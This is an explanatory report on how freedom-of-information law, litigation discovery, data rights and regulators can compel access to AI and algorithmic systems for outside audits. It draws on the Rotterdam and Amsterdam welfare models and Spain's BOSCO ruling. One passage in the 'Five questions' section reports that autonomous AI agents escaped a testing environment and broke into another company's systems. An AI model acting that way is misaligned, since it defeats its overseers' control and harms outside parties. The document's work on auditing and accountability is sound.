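# Legal Routes for Compelling Outside Access to Deployed AI Systems for Audit

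## What outside auditors ask for and how the law can force its release

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against some standard, such as accuracy, safety or equal treatment. Outside auditors examine and report on a system independently of its developer and operator. They include journalists, academics, non-profit groups and expert witnesses. The organisation under examination holds much of the information they need and can often refuse to share it. Several kinds of law can override a refusal: freedom-of-information statutes, the evidence rules of lawsuits, individuals' rights over their own data, rules on research access to online platforms, and the inspection powers of regulators. Legislators wrote most of these laws for purposes other than AI, and the laws differ considerably in who can use them and against whom.

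In October 2021 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, about the machine-learning models it used to score benefit applicants for risk of fraud. The agency refused at once. Over the next three years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the reporters sent dozens more requests, nearly all without success, and went to court twice. The agency would not release the code, the input variables, or even the number of people a model had flagged, because fraudsters might use the information to avoid detection. When the reporters tested the agency by asking for figures it had already published in its annual reports, it said those were confidential too.

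### What an auditor may need

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs, which anyone with an account on a commercial chatbot has. White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity and to modify the model. Sources differ on whether this includes source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts source code, training data and documentation in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access but usually not training data. A request or court order that asked only for "white-box access" would therefore invite a dispute about its scope, so naming each item is safer.

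*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the answers come from the system being tested. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, that queries alone cannot distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors of benefit-scoring systems are often worse off, because outsiders cannot submit a thousand invented applications and read the scores.

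Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its code they determine its outputs. An auditor who has both can run the model on any case, real or invented, and look inside it for the cause of a result. The weights do not record what happened to the people the system judged, and nobody can learn much about a large neural network by just reading them.

Source code means the human-readable instructions that train, run or surround a model, or that make up a rule-based program. A rule-based program's code contains the whole decision rule, so a careful reader can compare it with the law the program is supposed to apply. A learned model's code shows which inputs the developer chose and how training proceeded, but not what the model learned.

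Training data are the examples a model learned from. They can show that a group is missing or that past officials labelled people unfairly, but not how the finished model treats a different population. Output logs record what users asked a system and what it answered. They come closest to showing how the system behaves in actual use, including behaviour no tester thought to look for, but they rarely explain that behaviour and are full of other people's private information.

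Documentation covers everything the organisation wrote down about the system. The list in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), saved versions from earlier in training, internal evaluation results, records of computing use and letters from outsiders who raised concerns. A single document can reveal a problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed its benefit-fraud model in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed. The public learned of this because the Public Law Project obtained the assessment under freedom-of-information rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. But a request cannot produce an evaluation that was never done, and France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports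 that it had never audited its model for bias.

#### A benefit-scoring model in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant, none of them explicitly gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately. But the reporters could not check the city's findings on bias without test data, which data protection law barred the city from sharing, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city instead ran the reporters' tests on its own machines and gave them totals for each group.

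Those totals showed that in an early trial the model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than citizens. The city changed how much different past cases counted in training, and most of the gap disappeared. But when it used the corrected model on live applications from June to August 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. A programmer could not have predicted this reversal from the source code, even though the correction was visible there.

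Even with good data, auditors must judge which measure of bias to use. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, the original model flagged 43.88 percent of the non-Dutch and 25.86 percent of the Dutch, which looks like bias against foreigners. But the same table of results shows that, among the people the model flagged, the share flagged wrongly was higher for the Dutch, at 39.60 percent against 33.33 percent for the non-Dutch. Lighthouse Reports also had to trust the city, which could in principle have supplied false totals. It saw no sign of that, but the city could not fully reproduce its own numbers when it reran parts of the analysis.

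What auditors need most depends on what they suspect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with varying amounts of model access, data and computing power. Across 1,650 small models, more queries and computing power improved estimates of an unfair gap between two groups more than deeper access to the model did. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the answer to one input as the answer to another. The models were small and trained on artificial data, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for large ones, but the Amsterdam experience fits the result on fairness.

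### The legal routes

Companies sometimes give outside auditors access voluntarily, but they can refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic, a developer of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time), declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An auditor who is refused access needs to invoke a law that compels it or work with someone who can.

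A freedom-of-information (FOI) request uses a legal right of public access to ask a public body for records it holds. Typically anybody can make one without giving a reason. A private company's model is within reach only to the extent that a public body holds records about it. One public body may release records that another has refused to release. In Sweden, after years of refusals, reporters noticed that a supervisory agency, the ISF, had once examined the insurance agency's fraud model. They asked the ISF for its data and received the same dataset the insurance agency had refused to release. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes the data, which covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had selected 5,082 and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The model selected women at more than 1.5 times the rate of men, yet the random sample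 showed that women made no more mistakes on their applications. The reporters could prove unequal treatment but could not trace its source without the code or input variables. In Rotterdam, reporters obtained the source code, model file and training data together, which is rare.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which one side can make the other, and sometimes third parties, hand over evidence. Only the parties have this right, and they can use it against private companies as readily as against governments. An outside auditor normally takes part as an expert for one of the parties and sees what that party is entitled to see. The material must be relevant to a legal claim or defence, so curiosity about a model or a general worry about its safety is not enough.

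Individual access rights let people demand information from any organisation, public or private, that has processed their data. In the European Union, these rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Because each person's right covers only their own data and the decisions made about them, it gives a narrow view of a system, and an auditor can use it only with that person's help.

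The EU's Digital Services Act provides a newer form of access, for researchers. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to give non-public data to vetted researchers, meaning those a national authority has approved to receive it. An AI developer has this duty only if it runs such a platform or search engine.

Regulatory inspection is the power of a public authority to demand information from those it supervises. Outside auditors have no such power, but a complaint or a published investigation can prompt the authority to act. In June 2025, for example, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, cited the Lighthouse Reports article in its letter *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) to the insurance agency. IMY asked the agency to describe any AI system in use, the personal data involved and the number of people affected. It stated that the GDPR obliged the agency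 to supply all the information IMY needed for its task. The agency could mark particular details as secret and name the legal ground, but it could not leave them out.

The agency answered in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. It told Computer Weekly that it had done so to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation. IMY then closed the file. Its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), contains no ruling on whether the model had been lawful and no description of how it worked. Although the authority could compel answers, the public learned more about the model from the reporters, who could not. At EU level, the European Commission has inspection powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers are the companies that develop a model or service and place it on the market, and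 "general-purpose" is the AI Act's term for a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

### Trade secrets

The Swedish agency's stated fear was of fraudsters. Companies more often point to their competitors, and call the material a trade secret. Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions for that status:

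- The information is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The American test is similar. The federal definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers all kinds of business, scientific and technical information, expressly including programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also derive independent economic value from not being generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, another person who could profit from it. Before 2016, the definition referred to "the public" rather than to people who could profit from the secret. A frontier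 model's closely guarded weights would seem to meet both definitions comfortably, but weights that a company has posted for anyone to download would not meet them.

A trade secret gives a company a claim against people who take it wrongfully, but no general right to withhold it from everyone. The directive targets unauthorised copying and other conduct contrary to honest commercial practice, and the American statute targets "improper means" such as theft, bribery and espionage. These rules cover an engineer who carries source code to a rival, but not a regulator who demands the same code under a statute. Article 1(2) of the directive leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires disclosure, for reasons of public interest, to the public or to administrative or judicial authorities. Under Article 3(2), acquiring a secret is lawful to the extent that the law requires or allows it, and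 the preamble gives statutory audits as an example. The preamble also preserves people's right of access to their own personal data. In the United States, section 1833 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies, and Title 18 also grants immunity for disclosure in court filings made under seal (closed to the public).

These provisions only remove one objection to access. An auditor's right to see anything has to come from a separate access law, which may contain its own exception for commercial secrets, as FOI statutes commonly do. Under the directive's preamble, authorities that lawfully receive a secret remain bound by any confidentiality duties that EU or national law places on them.

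### Protective orders

Courts deal with the same tension through protective orders, which limit who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it. American federal courts issue them under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. As the court in *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al* explained, a judge may order that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way", and the side that wants the protection must show good cause. That side must also have first tried in good faith to settle the matter with its opponent, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for judges. Calling material a trade secret does not automatically protect it, as the American Association for Justice, a plaintiffs' lawyers' group with an interest in the point, has argued.

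A judge can forbid disclosure altogether, but usually the other side sees the material and accepts restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's model *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* protects sensitive material from public disclosure and from use outside the lawsuit. The second restriction is a serious one for auditors, because an expert who finds a serious flaw in a model while reading its code under such an order cannot publish the finding in a journal, or use it in another case, without permission. The plaintiff in *Biazari* wanted to share confidential discovery material with lawyers who were suing over related claims elsewhere, and the question had to go before a judge.

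Courts can also seal documents or have the judge read them in private, but the holder of the secret has to ask. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a company, WorldVue, that sued over trade secrets in Texas and may have put the secrets' legal status at risk through what came out in open court.

### Five questions for every case

The routes are easier to compare if each case answers the same questions:

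1. Who may ask?
2. What must they show?
3. What do they receive?
4. Under what conditions do they receive it?
5. What may they publish?

A recent inquiry at OpenAI shows how limited outside access can be when no law compels it. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, in what Goyal and colleagues call the sole external investigation. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

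The fifth question, whether the auditor can publish, is where an audit most easily loses its value to everyone else. FOI is generally the best route for this, since requesters can usually publish what they receive. Lighthouse Reports, for example, posted its Swedish dataset and analysis online. Discovery may produce far richer evidence that never leaves the case file. Voluntary access has the same weakness. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

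## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, released under freedom-of-information law

The Dutch city of Rotterdam has about 30,000 residents on welfare and investigates some of them each year for payments they should not have received. From 2017, it used a machine-learning model, developed with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose many of the people it investigated. The model gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring recipients each year. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, some investigations involved only document checks and others a home visit, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

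The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It was trained on past investigations, in which the fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees in sequence. Each tree gave a person a number based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female. Each new tree corrected errors of the earlier ones, and the risk score was the scaled total of all 500 numbers.

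Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021, although the entry *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives February 2022 as the end date. External auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

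### How the reporters obtained the files

Lighthouse Reports and its partners sent more than 100 records requests in eight European countries, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the reporters' own account. (Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives the number of countries as a dozen.) The reporters usually began by asking an agency's press office questions to learn what kind of system it used and how cooperative it would be. Their template request covered everything from training data to caseworker handbooks. If an agency seemed hostile, they split the template up and asked for technical documents first, because an agency can reject a broad request on procedural grounds and the documents would still support a story if the agency later refused to release the code.

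In response to the first request, Rotterdam deliberately released the source code for training the model, a list of the variables and their relative importance, performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. When the reporters searched the code, they noticed that the model file, which they needed to calculate anyone's score, was missing.

Getting the model file took about another year. Rotterdam withheld it under an exemption for disclosures that would hinder the control of crimes or administrative offences, arguing that fraudsters could use the file to game the system. The reporters appealed while also negotiating with city officials. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic training data (invented records with similar statistical patterns), which the reporters could have used to train an approximate copy of the model. At another it agreed to let them run tests in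 its basement, on a computer with no network connection, and take away only totals. It backed out both times. Whenever officials stopped replying, the reporters filed new requests, which brought in a few more documents.

In September 2022 an independent committee heard the appeal. Its chair asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF, which suggests the subject was unfamiliar to her. Days later the city invited the reporters to city hall and agreed to hand over the file. This release was also deliberate, but the city made it under pressure. Lighthouse Reports mentions the prospect of court action, and the reporters believe they would never have received the file without the informal talks. The release appears to have been a settlement, which gives other requesters no ruling to cite. Accenture had helped to build the model, but FOI law applied to the file because the city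 held it.

Rotterdam released the training data by accident. The city had refused to provide them on privacy grounds and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable's distribution. In the code behind the charts, the reporters found the individual records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The records also lacked the labels showing who had broken the rules. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data. They decided to keep the records under restricted access until publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

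The reporters could publish what the city had deliberately given them. They posted their materials and results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that others could run the Rotterdam model and test their own ideas.

### How the audit worked

The reporters loaded the model file into R, a programming language for statistics, fed it rows of data and recorded the scores. They counted the highest 10 percent of scores as high risk, as the city's own code did. They then tested two definitions of equal treatment. Simple statistical parity requires that two groups have the same probability of a high-risk label:

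P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means a high-risk label and G is the group, for instance women or men. To test this, the reporters compared the scores of the real men and women in the training data. But a gap might come from something else that differs between the groups, such as age. Controlled statistical parity excludes this by holding the other characteristics, C, constant:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

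For this test, the reporters made two copies of the training data. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, kept all other data the same, and scored both copies. Any difference between a person's two scores must come from gender.

In the gender test, switching everyone from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02. This small change raised the share of people above the threshold from about 9 percent to about 11.3 percent, so a woman was 1.25 times as likely to reach it as an otherwise identical man. Among the real men and women, the average gap was only 0.01 because other characteristics partly hid the effect. Age had a far larger effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher.

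The reporters also changed several characteristics at once to build profiles of typical recipients. The table gives results from the controlled tests.

| Comparison | How many times as likely to score above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement and people who had passed it 720 days earlier | More than 1.5 |
| People with poor Dutch and people with strong Dutch | About 2.2 |
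| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

The two methods gave different results for parents. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the training data, but when the reporters changed everyone's data to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09. Much of the difference came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

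Many inputs depend on one another (a person recorded as childless cannot have two children), so the reporters used the source code and data to find more than 130 such rules and avoid creating impossible profiles. They also found a script that checked whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, but said that similar internal assessments had found bias and led it to suspend the model.

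### Limits of the tests and the city's response

The missing labels were the most serious limitation. Without them, the reporters could not tell whether young people or mothers had broken the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about one group than another. A model that looks for rule-breaking will give some groups higher scores if they break the rules more often, so a failure of statistical parity does not by itself prove that the scores were wrong. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges this, and adds that recorded rates may reflect whom the city chose to investigate.

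The training data were also unrepresentative. About half of the people in them had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent of a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative dataset would have had about 880, so the model was trained on very little data about the group it scored most harshly. The results apply only to the version in use in 2020 and 2021, since the city retrained the model every year.

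Rotterdam had three weeks to respond before publication, and accepted the overall findings. It said it had changed the selection of variables four times before withdrawing the model, and had concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city was then still working on a replacement, but later gave up because it could not rule out bias, according to its entry in the Algorithm Register. The same entry wrongly states that the model did not process age or health status. The city's own evaluations ranked age as by far the most important variable, and the inputs included recipients' mental health history.

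Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) think that much of this was visible without the model file. Their paper, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argues that the bias could have been identified before the model went into use by examining its categories against the history of Dutch welfare policy. They worked from a list of variables in a public letter that a city alderman wrote in 2021. The list shows that the city scored people on language and family life, but not how much each variable counted. Some of the effects were also hard to guess. For example, speakers of Turkish were under-represented in the high-risk group.

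### What other agencies released

No other agency in the original investigation gave the reporters as much as Rotterdam did. Some sent technical documents or code, but not both. In Spain the reporters had less technical access and wrote about the caseworkers who used the algorithms. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, which scores more than 13 million households, at first refused, and Lighthouse Reports lost an appeal. Two campaign groups then persuaded the national commission on access to documents that CNAF should release the code of earlier versions, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*. CNAF gave unredacted code to one of the groups, La Quadrature du Net, and to the newspaper Le Monde. In the United States, agencies often call such material proprietary, according to Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

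Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has mostly released paperwork. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, analysed 51 requests about automated fraud detection sent to DWP through a public website since 2018. DWP fully answered seven, partly answered 24, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information requested in the other four. The requests produced 44 documents, many heavily redacted, including data-sharing agreements and impact assessments. These documents and DWP's replies showed that it had developed at least five models for scoring claimants and had trained the main one on past applications for benefit advances.

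Results depended heavily on whether requesters persisted. In four cases DWP released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees FOI law in Britain. DWP also refused to give two requesters its 2024 fairness analysis, then gave it to a third.

One of the persistent requesters was Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In April 2022 he asked for data protection impact assessments, which cover a project's risks to people's data, from DWP's fraud-intelligence unit. DWP refused, but it released redacted copies in February 2023, during the ICO's investigation, and removed more redactions during a tribunal hearing in May 2024. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the rest of the appeal in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), almost four years after the request.

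DWP can also refuse requests because of cost. In April 2026 the ICO allowed it to reject a request about its algorithms because answering would exceed the legal cost limit (*Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2026). The same year, a tribunal found that DWP held more information about the algorithm that sequenced people's moves to Universal Credit, but that the cost limit applied, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*.

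### The privacy objection

Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw training data. Each row of Rotterdam's data described one person's health, relationships and finances in up to 315 columns, and someone who knew that person might recognise them even without a name. In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal noted that a release under the FOI Act is a release to the whole world and that the authority cannot attach conditions to it, so an FOI officer has no equivalent of a protective order.

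The objection is much weaker against auditing itself. Lighthouse Reports generated a synthetic dataset and repeated every test on it, mostly with similar results. It needed the leaked records to do this, but a city could generate such data itself and release them. Synthetic data can distort results, however. In the simple comparison, they showed men slightly more likely than women to score as high risk, while the real records showed the opposite. The controlled test on synthetic data still found that being female raised the score. Tests on the agency's own computers, as in Amsterdam, avoid that problem if the auditor can trust the agency's totals.

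### The gaming objection

The reporters called the gaming argument "completely baseless" for the algorithms they had investigated. Most of the inputs that mattered in Rotterdam's model were hard or impossible to change. Being older lowered a claimant's score, for example, but claimants can't change their age. This reasoning is convincing for age but less so for all 315 inputs, because a claimant could misreport the length of a relationship or the number of people in the home. Someone with the model file could also try different answers until the score fell, just as the reporters tried different answers to find high-risk profiles.

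British tribunals have accepted the objection on fairly thin evidence. In the Hurfurt case, DWP cited two large benefit frauds, but the tribunal saw no suggestion that the criminals had used DWP data or known how DWP processed it. One group had used stolen identities, and the other had repeatedly submitted false documents until claims succeeded. The tribunal still found a real and significant risk, partly on the common-sense ground that a thief prefers a place without cameras. It also held that the public interest favoured secrecy, partly because most of the redacted text did not concern AI or bias.

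An earlier case had required little evidence for this kind of prediction. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, wanted the eight criteria that the Home Office used to identify possible sham marriages, but the Home Office disclosed only some of them. Two professors gave evidence that the tribunal should assess separately whether people could realistically manipulate each criterion. In *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the Upper Tribunal judge held that the lower tribunal did not have to do this or have examples of past gaming. The judge was looking only for legal errors, so the ruling does not establish that gaming was likely. The professors were also at a disadvantage because they had not seen the criteria.

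The professors' method still seems better, and it would lead to different answers for different records. The risk is greatest for the model file of a system in current use and much smaller for a retired model. Rotterdam released its file only after it had stopped using the model, and the French commission likewise backed the release of earlier versions. CNAF has since gone further and published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of that code in court, according to a filing by its opponent, La Quadrature du Net (2026).

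The argument that disclosure helps people game the system is even weaker for fairness results, because a fraudster can't use a table of error rates by age group to work out what to write on a form. DWP once cited the prevention of crime to refuse a request for such an analysis. It now publishes one, titled *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning model*.

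## The BOSCO ruling on government source code in Spain

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, had asked for the code seven years earlier. The decision gives other requesters a ruling to cite, which Rotterdam's release did not.

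The discount, called the *bono social*, takes 35 percent off the energy charge for vulnerable consumers and 50 percent for those with even lower incomes. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), people can qualify if their income is below a limit, which circumstances such as disability can raise. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income.

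People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks the details against government records and reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. It gives no reasons for a yes or a no. The company must follow the result, and no official reviews it.

Unlike Rotterdam's system, BOSCO is not a trained model. Its programmers turned the regulations into instructions, and the program applies those instructions to everyone.

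### How Civio found errors without the code

The government tightened the rules for the discount and required existing recipients to reapply by the end of 2018. Civio and the Spanish markets regulator, the CNMC, built an online tool that told people whether they qualified. Some users then reported that the tool had found them eligible but their electricity company had turned them down, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions*. Civio looked into these cases, suspected that BOSCO was the cause, and asked for its technical documents and code.

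It later obtained the documents, which revealed two faults in BOSCO. Large families qualify regardless of income, but BOSCO still tried to look up their tax records. If the applicant had not consented to the lookup, BOSCO reported that it could not perform the calculation, and the company passed that message on. BOSCO also refused people with widow's or widower's pensions who applied as pensioners, even when their income was low enough to qualify them by the other route.

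These faults were in the design, so a description of the design was enough to find them. Civio wanted the source code so it could check for places where the program departed from its specification, which the description could not show.

The number of people receiving the discount is much weaker evidence of error, because many people never applied. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE, reports that BOSCO approved nearly 1.5 million recipients, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Civio estimated that almost two million earlier recipients had not tried to renew, and blamed a complicated process and a lack of information.

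### From the request to the Supreme Court

*Sentencia nº 143/2021* (Juzgado Central de lo Contencioso-Administrativo nº 8, 2021) reproduces the request Civio sent on 17 September 2018. Civio asked for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests that checked the program against that specification, the source code of the version then in use, and anything else that would explain how the program worked. Spanish freedom of information law lets anyone make such a request without giving a reason.

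| Date | Body | Result for Civio |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Ministry for the Ecological Transition | No reply, which counted as a refusal |
| 18 February 2019 | Transparency council, which hears FOI complaints | Won everything except the source code |
| 30 December 2021 | Central administrative court no. 8 | Lost, with €2,000 in costs |
| 30 April 2024 | National Court | Lost, with €1,500 in costs |
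| 11 September 2025 | Supreme Court | Won access to the source code |

The transparency council rejected the ministry's security objection because the ministry had barely explained it. However, the council decided that copyright protected the source code, though not the specification or the test results. The ministry then gave Civio a functional analysis, which described what the program did and how, and a set of test cases, which listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

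The first judge thought these documents already showed that BOSCO worked correctly, although Civio had used them to show the opposite. The judge reasoned that cases where BOSCO could not do the calculation were not refusals, because the applicant would be asked for more documents. But the version of the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes requires the company to reject the application in that situation.

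The judge also reasoned that a public body, not a program, made the decision, and that applicants could challenge it in the usual way. This is doubtful. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a commentary by Susana de la Sierra, points out that the final step is private, because the electricity company either applies the discount to a bill or does not. Applicants therefore have to complain under consumer law. Even a successful complaint would correct only one person's bill and might leave the fault in the program.

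Civio also asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that decided who qualified. The first judge refused to consider this request because Civio had raised it too late, in its closing submissions, and the National Court agreed. Meanwhile, the transparency council began to support access to public algorithms in other cases, and it had withdrawn as an opposing party by the time Civio's appeal reached the Supreme Court.

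### The intellectual-property objection

The ministry argued that anyone who obtained the code could copy a program that the state had developed and owned. Spanish law excludes regulations and official acts from copyright, and Civio's boldest reply was that this exclusion covered BOSCO because the program was in effect the regulation that each applicant faced. The Tribunal Supremo instead treated BOSCO as an ordinary computer program with ordinary copyright protection, which Civio had accepted by the time of the hearing.

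Civio won anyway, because Spain's transparency law limits when an authority can refuse access. Article 14 lists intellectual property among the interests that can be grounds for refusal, but each refusal must be justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the authority must consider whether a stronger public or private interest favours access. The court read the exceptions narrowly and held that a mere risk of unauthorised copying was not enough to refuse access.

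The court then considered the main purpose of copyright, which is to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose carried much less weight here, because the state had written BOSCO itself to meet a requirement of electricity law and was not competing with anybody. The court weighed this against the public's interest in checking whether a program that decided on help for poor households followed the law.

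The court added that the state could easily reduce any remaining risk by attaching conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or using it for other purposes without permission, a signed undertaking or a duty of confidentiality. A Spanish agency that followed these examples could let an auditor read the code but forbid its publication, which a British agency could not do. The auditor might still be able to describe a fault, but other people could not check the finding.

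### The security objection

The government relied on two expert reports. In one, a senior IT official warned that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws the defenders do not yet know about. The official said they might then gain access to records of applicants' income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other report, the National Cryptologic Centre concluded that releasing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

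Civio replied that only electricity companies could access BOSCO, and only from controlled environments. Good programmers keep passwords in separate files, so the code should not contain any. The government could also leave out the code that connected BOSCO to other databases, since Civio only wanted the part that worked out eligibility.

The Supreme Court reviews questions of law, so it had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure would increase the risk. But it found that the National Court had never weighed this risk against the public interest, as the law required. The Supreme Court also saw a problem for the government in the Cryptologic Centre's conclusion that disclosure makes every application more vulnerable. If that were a sufficient reason to refuse, nobody could ever obtain source code from a public body.

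The court noted that the code contained no applicants' personal data, but it still considered the risk that attackers might use the code to reach such data. It also thought openness could improve security, because officials would take more care and outsiders could find flaws early. It gave the example of Radar COVID, the government's contact-tracing app, whose code the state had published.

The court's reasoning is enough to reject a blanket rule against releasing code, but it does not show that releasing BOSCO's code carried little risk. Radar COVID is also an imperfect comparison, since BOSCO connects to tax and social security databases. Civio's offer to do without the connection code seems a better answer to the security concern, because it would have removed much of the material that worried the government while leaving the rules Civio wanted to check.

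### Does the ruling cover every public algorithm?

Civio says the ruling applies to any algorithm or program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. This is right in that agencies can no longer refuse access just by citing copyright or security, but it doesn't follow that they must release the source code every time. The court wrote that transparency "may require" access to source code, and that people should be able to learn an algorithm's main features "to a greater or lesser extent". In some cases, a clear explanation or part of the code might be enough.

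Several features of BOSCO made Civio's case unusually strong:

- It determined the outcome by itself and gave no reasons. Spain's data protection authority had already classed its results as automated decisions under the GDPR.
- It controlled a social benefit for people who could least afford a mistake, and a single error could affect thousands of them.
- No independent authority supervised such programs.
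- The state had written the program and owned it.

The court also gave weight to Civio's work as a public watchdog. Anyone may request information in Spain, but a court can consider the requester's purpose when it balances the interests, so an auditor has good reason to explain why they want the information.

The result could be different for another system. The FSFE describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer requested the source code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates, and lost. Under the Spanish approach, the public interest in that code would be weaker than in BOSCO's because the app does not decide anyone's rights, but there might also be less reason to keep it secret.

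The ruling gives requesters only limited help against the objection, raised by Rotterdam and DWP, that disclosing a fraud-detection model would help people game it. BOSCO's rules were already public, so the code could not teach applicants much about how to cheat. The government invoked the exception for inspection and supervision, but the court dismissed it because neither the government nor the lower courts had explained why it applied. An agency that could show how claimants might manipulate a particular fraud score would have a better argument.

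### What happened after the ruling

It is unclear whether the ministry has delivered the code. As of August 2026, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio's page of case documents, listed nothing later than the judgment. The page publishes the functional analysis and the test cases, but not the code or any findings from it. The court established a right to look for further errors, but there is no public evidence yet of what such a search would find.

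The effect on other agencies is also uncertain. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes a €25,000 grant to Civio from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital-rights litigation. In August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that cited the judgment, and its priorities included algorithms in social security and public employment services. It planned to record how agencies were failing to comply and their arguments, then choose two or three cases to take to court. Vink mentions administrations that refuse to comply but does not name any.

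Civio expects to sue again, which is not very surprising, because a court has to weigh the interests separately for each system and an agency can always argue that its program is different. Civio's litigation took seven years, and an agency could replace its software several times in that time. The next requester should have an easier case, since the legal test is settled and the transparency council now favours access, but the ruling does not make agencies answer quickly.

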